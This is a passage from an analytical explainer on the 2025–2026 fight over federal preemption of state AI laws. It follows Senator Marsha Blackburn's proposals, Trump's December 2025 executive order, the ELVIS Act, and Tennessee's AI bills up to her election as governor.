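The effect of the governors' letter is harder to show. The letter asked Congress to remove the moratorium completely, but two days later Blackburn agreed to keep a five-year version, which makes it less likely that the letter caused her later reversal. The new development between Sunday night and Monday night was the attack on the compromise's wording, which Axios (2025) credited to advocacy groups. The Daily Caller News Foundation did list Republican governors among those whose outcry over the compromise made her withdraw. Some governors may have called her, but their letter was written before the compromise existed.

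The letter probably still helped. Explaining her position on the Senate floor, Blackburn regretted not finding a compromise that would protect "our Governors", along with state legislators, attorneys general and worried House members. She cited the 17 governors again in her column a week later. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) includes governors in a conservative campaign that had been eroding support for the moratorium. The activist Mike Davis, also part of the campaign, went on Steve Bannon's show and asked viewers to call their senators and reject what he called "AI amnesty".

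The list of signatures may also have swayed some senators. Graham, Daines, Grassley and Lummis were all weighing the issue or leaning towards Cruz on 26 June, and the governors of their four states signed the next day. Nobody can tell from the vote whether this influenced them, because senators who had changed their minds and senators who had merely given up voted the same way.

Lee's influence is even harder to isolate. Because he signed, Tennessee's governor and attorney general had both publicly opposed the moratorium before Blackburn made her deal, so it would have been awkward for her to defend the compromise as a protection for Tennessee's artists if either had rejected it. But there is no public record of what, if anything, Lee told her that weekend.

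Cruz also hurt his own effort by tying the moratorium to broadband money. This let opponents warn states about their existing grants, and Axios concluded that the tactic "backfired".

Finally, Republicans had few votes to spare. They could lose only three senators on the whole bill and lost all three, so Vice President JD Vance had to break a 50–50 tie. The House then passed the Senate's version by 218 to 214 on 3 July, with two Republicans against, according to Inside Privacy. Two more Republican defections would have tied the vote and defeated the bill. Greene had threatened to vote no if the moratorium was still in it, and Andrews reported that she was not the only one. So even a compromise that passed the Senate easily could have endangered the bill in the House. Members of Congress often make threats like this and then vote yes, but Republican leaders wanted the bill on Trump's desk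 by 4 July and had little reason to test whether Greene meant it.

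## Where did Tennessee's leaders stand on later preemption efforts?

After the 2025 vote, Blackburn began writing a federal AI bill that would preempt some state laws, including future state laws on cloned voices. Tennessee's legislators kept drafting AI bills, and the White House got the most ambitious one cut back. Lee signed a narrower AI law in 2026.

### The defence bill and the December order

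Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to a defence bill that Congress had to pass. The attempt failed in early December 2025, and Trump turned to an executive order, which he signed on 11 December with Cruz and Lutnick beside him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

A president can't override state laws, because only Congress can pass a law that preempts them. The law firm Loeb & Loeb made this point in Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"*. Trump's order therefore relied on other kinds of pressure:

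- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance as unconstitutional burdens on interstate commerce.
- **Money.** The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, and was to set conditions on states' BEAD money. Other departments could consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
- **A proposal for Congress.** Two White House advisers were to recommend a federal law that preempted conflicting state ones.

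The order directed the advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own purchases of AI. According to Loeb & Loeb, this exception limited only the proposal, so it gave no protection against the lawsuits or the loss of funds.

Blackburn welcomed the order, although its BEAD condition revived much of what her amendment had removed from the budget bill five months earlier. In her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 19 December, she said Trump had "rightfully called on Congress to pass federal standards". In *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI* (2026), she contrasted the order with a moratorium that would have removed state protections and put nothing in their place. She didn't mention the task force or the broadband money, both of which could be used against states before Congress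 had passed anything.

Bloomberg Government named Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders as Republican governors whom the order put at odds with Trump, but it did not name Lee. If the task force sued Tennessee, Skrmetti's office would have to defend the state's law.

### Blackburn's own bill

Blackburn published an outline of her proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in December 2025 and a draft of nearly 300 pages on 18 March 2026. She told a Senate hearing that day that the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this", according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). A White House spokesperson didn't directly address her proposal. A source said she had worked on it with the White House and shown it to Cruz before releasing it, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026).

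The draft combines KOSA and the NO FAKES Act with several other bills. Chatbot developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. People could sue AI developers over defective products. The draft would repeal Section 230 after two years, ending the 1996 provision's protection of websites from liability for what their users post. Training AI on copyrighted work without permission would no longer count as fair use.

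Senator Marsha Blackburn described all this as "one federal rulebook", but the draft would leave a lot of state law in place. It would also displace less than her office's outline, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine Intelligence*, had proposed. The table compares the outline with the draft, which her office published under the same title. The entry on child safety follows the law firm Steptoe's reading.

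| State laws on | December 2025 outline | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from the most advanced ("frontier") AI models | Preempted | Section dropped |
| Digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness | "Largely" preempted | New claims preempted, existing ones kept |
| Children's safety online | Not specified | Preempted only where they conflict; states may protect minors more |
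| Any subject, if generally applicable | Kept | Kept |

The draft's most important provision, in the last row, would keep the rest of the Act from preempting any "generally applicable law", including one that addresses AI. Experts disagreed in 2025 about what that phrase meant, and the draft doesn't define it. But the draft leaves out the "undue or disproportionate burden" test that critics had attacked in Blackburn's compromise with Cruz, so a state defending its law wouldn't also have to argue that the law avoids such a burden.

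The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warned clients in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) not to assume they could drop their state compliance programmes, because state laws on transparency, bias audits and algorithmic accountability might well stay in force under the bill.

State attorneys general, including Skrmetti, could also sue chatbot developers under the new federal duty of care. They would normally have to notify the Federal Trade Commission first, and could not sue a company over a violation while the commission was already suing it.

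### What would happen to the ELVIS Act?

The December outline threatened the ELVIS Act, at least on paper, because it said the bill would "largely preempt" state laws on digital replicas, and Tennessee's is the best known of them. In her January column, Blackburn praised the ELVIS Act but also said her bill "would preempt state protections with strong federal guardrails".

The March text would preserve much more of it. The text would preempt state claims over digital replicas in "an expressive work", such as a song or film, but not claims that existed on the day before enactment. A separate clause preserves existing claims over products that can make replicas.

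The Nashville singer whose voice someone cloned with an app could still sue both the uploader and the app's maker under the ELVIS Act, and she would gain a federal claim against each. An individual who knowingly posted the fake would owe her at least $5,000 per work. A company that knowingly distributed an app designed mainly to clone her voice would typically owe at least $25,000. These minimums would help her if she couldn't prove her losses, since Tennessee's law awards actual losses and profits.

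The drawback for Tennessee is that it could no longer add to its law. A voice-cloning app that wasn't built to imitate anyone in particular may escape the ELVIS Act, and the federal claim has a similar gap. If Tennessee's legislators later created a new claim to close the gap, the draft would probably preempt that claim when the cloned voice appeared in a song.

Senator Marsha Blackburn and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons also introduced a revised NO FAKES Act as a separate bill on 20 May 2026. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), lists "preempting future state laws" on digital replicas among the bill's purposes. The cosponsors included Hagerty, Tennessee's other senator, and Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. The Nashville Songwriters Association said the bill "emulates the ELVIS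 ACT".

This version would spare state claims that existed on 2 January 2025, no matter when Congress passes it. The ELVIS Act took effect six months before that date. Donaldson (2026) wrote in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the bill would not preempt the act, while according to the law blog Byte Back (2026) it "would likely fall within" the exception. Donaldson seems right, since the exception covers claims "regarding digital replicas" and a suit over a cloned voice is plainly such a claim. Sanders's state, Arkansas, could fare worse, because its law on the use of people's likenesses, which the governors had boasted of in their letter, dates from 2025 and so probably misses the cutoff.

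### Did Blackburn change sides?

Her bill mostly continues her 2025 position. She wanted states to be free to act only until Congress set a national standard, and she named KOSA as the kind of law that should come before preemption. Her draft would enact KOSA and preempt state law in the same bill.

Several opponents of the moratorium saw it that way too. Mike Davis and Steve Bannon, who had campaigned against "AI amnesty", endorsed the outline in December. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists Americans for Responsible Innovation among the draft's supporters, although the group had attacked her compromise with Cruz. Her office chose which endorsements to publish, but a group that objected to preemption as such is unlikely to have supplied one.

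Her support for Trump's order is harder to reconcile with what she said in 2025. If states should be free to act until Congress does, the federal government shouldn't sue them or withhold their broadband money in the meantime. She could reply that the order's main purpose was to get Congress to act, but it put pressure on states whether or not Congress did.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's emphasis also changed. In 2025 she talked about what Tennessee would lose. By March 2026 she was complaining, in her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about a "patchwork of state laws that has hindered AI innovation", which had been Cruz's argument.

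### The White House framework and the critics

The White House published its own framework on 20 March, two days after Blackburn's draft, and Steptoe's comparison shows that the two differed widely. The White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when someone else used their models to break the law. States would keep their child safety, consumer protection and fraud laws, along with generally applicable laws.

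The ELVIS Act's rule on voice-cloning tools might conflict with this. An app's maker could say that Tennessee was punishing it for what its users did. A singer whose voice was cloned could answer that distributing the tool was the maker's own offence, and that the White House itself wanted federal protection against the unauthorised commercial use of AI-generated likenesses.

Blackburn said in April that her bill "would accomplish the goals" of the framework, but her draft conflicted with it on two points. The White House warned against open-ended liability, while her draft would create new ways to sue AI developers. The White House also wanted the courts to decide whether AI training is fair use, while her draft would settle the question in favour of copyright owners.

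The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, preferred the White House version. In *Profile in Cowardice* (2026), it agreed that the state patchwork was a problem but called Blackburn's draft a "blueprint for expansive federal control". It argued that KOSA's duty of care was vague and that, without Section 230, platforms would either stop moderating posts or severely restrict users' speech. This is a serious objection if the bill is meant to lighten regulation, but it has less force against someone who, like Blackburn, wants AI companies to carry more liability.

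Defenders of state law objected to preemption itself. In the same week as Blackburn's draft, House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect states' power to pass AI safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, had already said that Trump's order did nothing about the harms AI causes and was "designed to chill state-level action," an effect soon seen in Tennessee.

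### The White House call about Yager's bill

Ken Yager, a Republican state senator, sponsored SB 2171, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. One part of the bill imposed safety and transparency rules on frontier developers, much as California and New York had done, and the other dealt with chatbots and younger users.

Yager told the state Senate's judiciary committee on 24 March that the bill was "dear to my heart", and described families harmed by companion chatbots. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* recounts that two weeks later he supported an amendment that removed the frontier rules. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* reported that he told a committee on 7 April, after a phone call that morning, that the bill had changed "at the suggestion of the White House" and now covered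 "only chatbots".

Lawmakers in other states also faced federal pressure. Axios found that a Nebraska Republican's bill had also been narrowed to chatbots after White House officials contacted lawmakers there, and that the White House had sent a letter opposing a Republican bill in Utah. MultiState reported that Missouri could lose $900 million in broadband money over an AI liability bill. One Republican state legislator, whom Axios did not name, complained of "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be". A White House official said the administration was eager to work with partners on a framework "that serves all Americans".

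The House passed its version of the reduced bill, HB 1898, by 94 votes to 0 on 16 April, with 15 Republican sponsors and one Democrat. But the Senate had sent Yager's version back to its Commerce and Labor Committee the day before. HB 1898 almost certainly died in the Senate. Its history in LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) ends with its arrival there on 20 April, and it is not among the commercial laws in State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026), compiled on 8 July.

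The White House clearly caused the cut on 7 April, but its role in the bill's failure is much less clear, because the remaining chatbot rules were the kind of child protection that Trump's advisers had said states could keep.

### What reached Lee

Because HB 1898 stalled in the Senate, Lee never had to choose between signing it and vetoing it.

Lee signed SB 1580, which addresses AI systems that pose as mental health professionals. The White House framework would probably have allowed such a law as consumer protection, so signing it carried little risk of a fight with Trump.

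SB 1700 also became law, but in a much weaker form than its sponsors first proposed. Two Democrats, Raumesh Akbari and Harold Love Jr., introduced it as the Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act, a consumer protection bill. The Senate amended it twice on 14 April and passed it 31 to 0, and the House passed it 90 to 0 a week later, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1700* (2026). The state's list records it as Public Chapter 1082, which orders a study of whether and how to regulate AI systems and chatbots. A state research body, the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), will carry out the study. The bill went to Lee on 11 May and took effect on 22 May.

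### From the June offer to the November election

Congress was moving closer to the bargain Blackburn had wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on 4 June that would preempt state laws for three years. Unlike the moratorium, it included federal rules. The summary from Obernolte's office, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, opens with a title on the governance of frontier AI and provides for independent organisations to verify developers' work. One safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

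Six days later, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the White House was offering to back KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a national requirement to check users' ages if Congress overrode the states' AI laws. Free speech advocates objected. The offer was close to the trade Blackburn had described when she walked away from Cruz's deal, and two of the three items were her own bills.

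Both bills made some progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June, although some senators worried about its effect on legitimate speech. By mid-July the House had passed a package on children's online safety, according to *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026). However, the version of KOSA that a House committee had forwarded in March lacked the duty of care that was central to Blackburn's bill.

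*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a bill in September that would combine a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass a Senate bill that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, a description that fits the NO FAKES Act. Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). This was a bad sign for any trade of preemption for her bills, which would need Cruz's cooperation because he chaired the Commerce Committee.

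Tennessee elected Blackburn governor on 3 November 2026. She will succeed Lee, who could not run again because of term limits. The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, issued its own principles on AI that month.

As governor, Blackburn will have to decide what to do with state AI bills like Yager's. If he brings back his original version, it is unclear from her proposals whether she would support it. Her December 2025 outline would have preempted the bill's rules for frontier developers, but she had dropped that part of her proposal by March.
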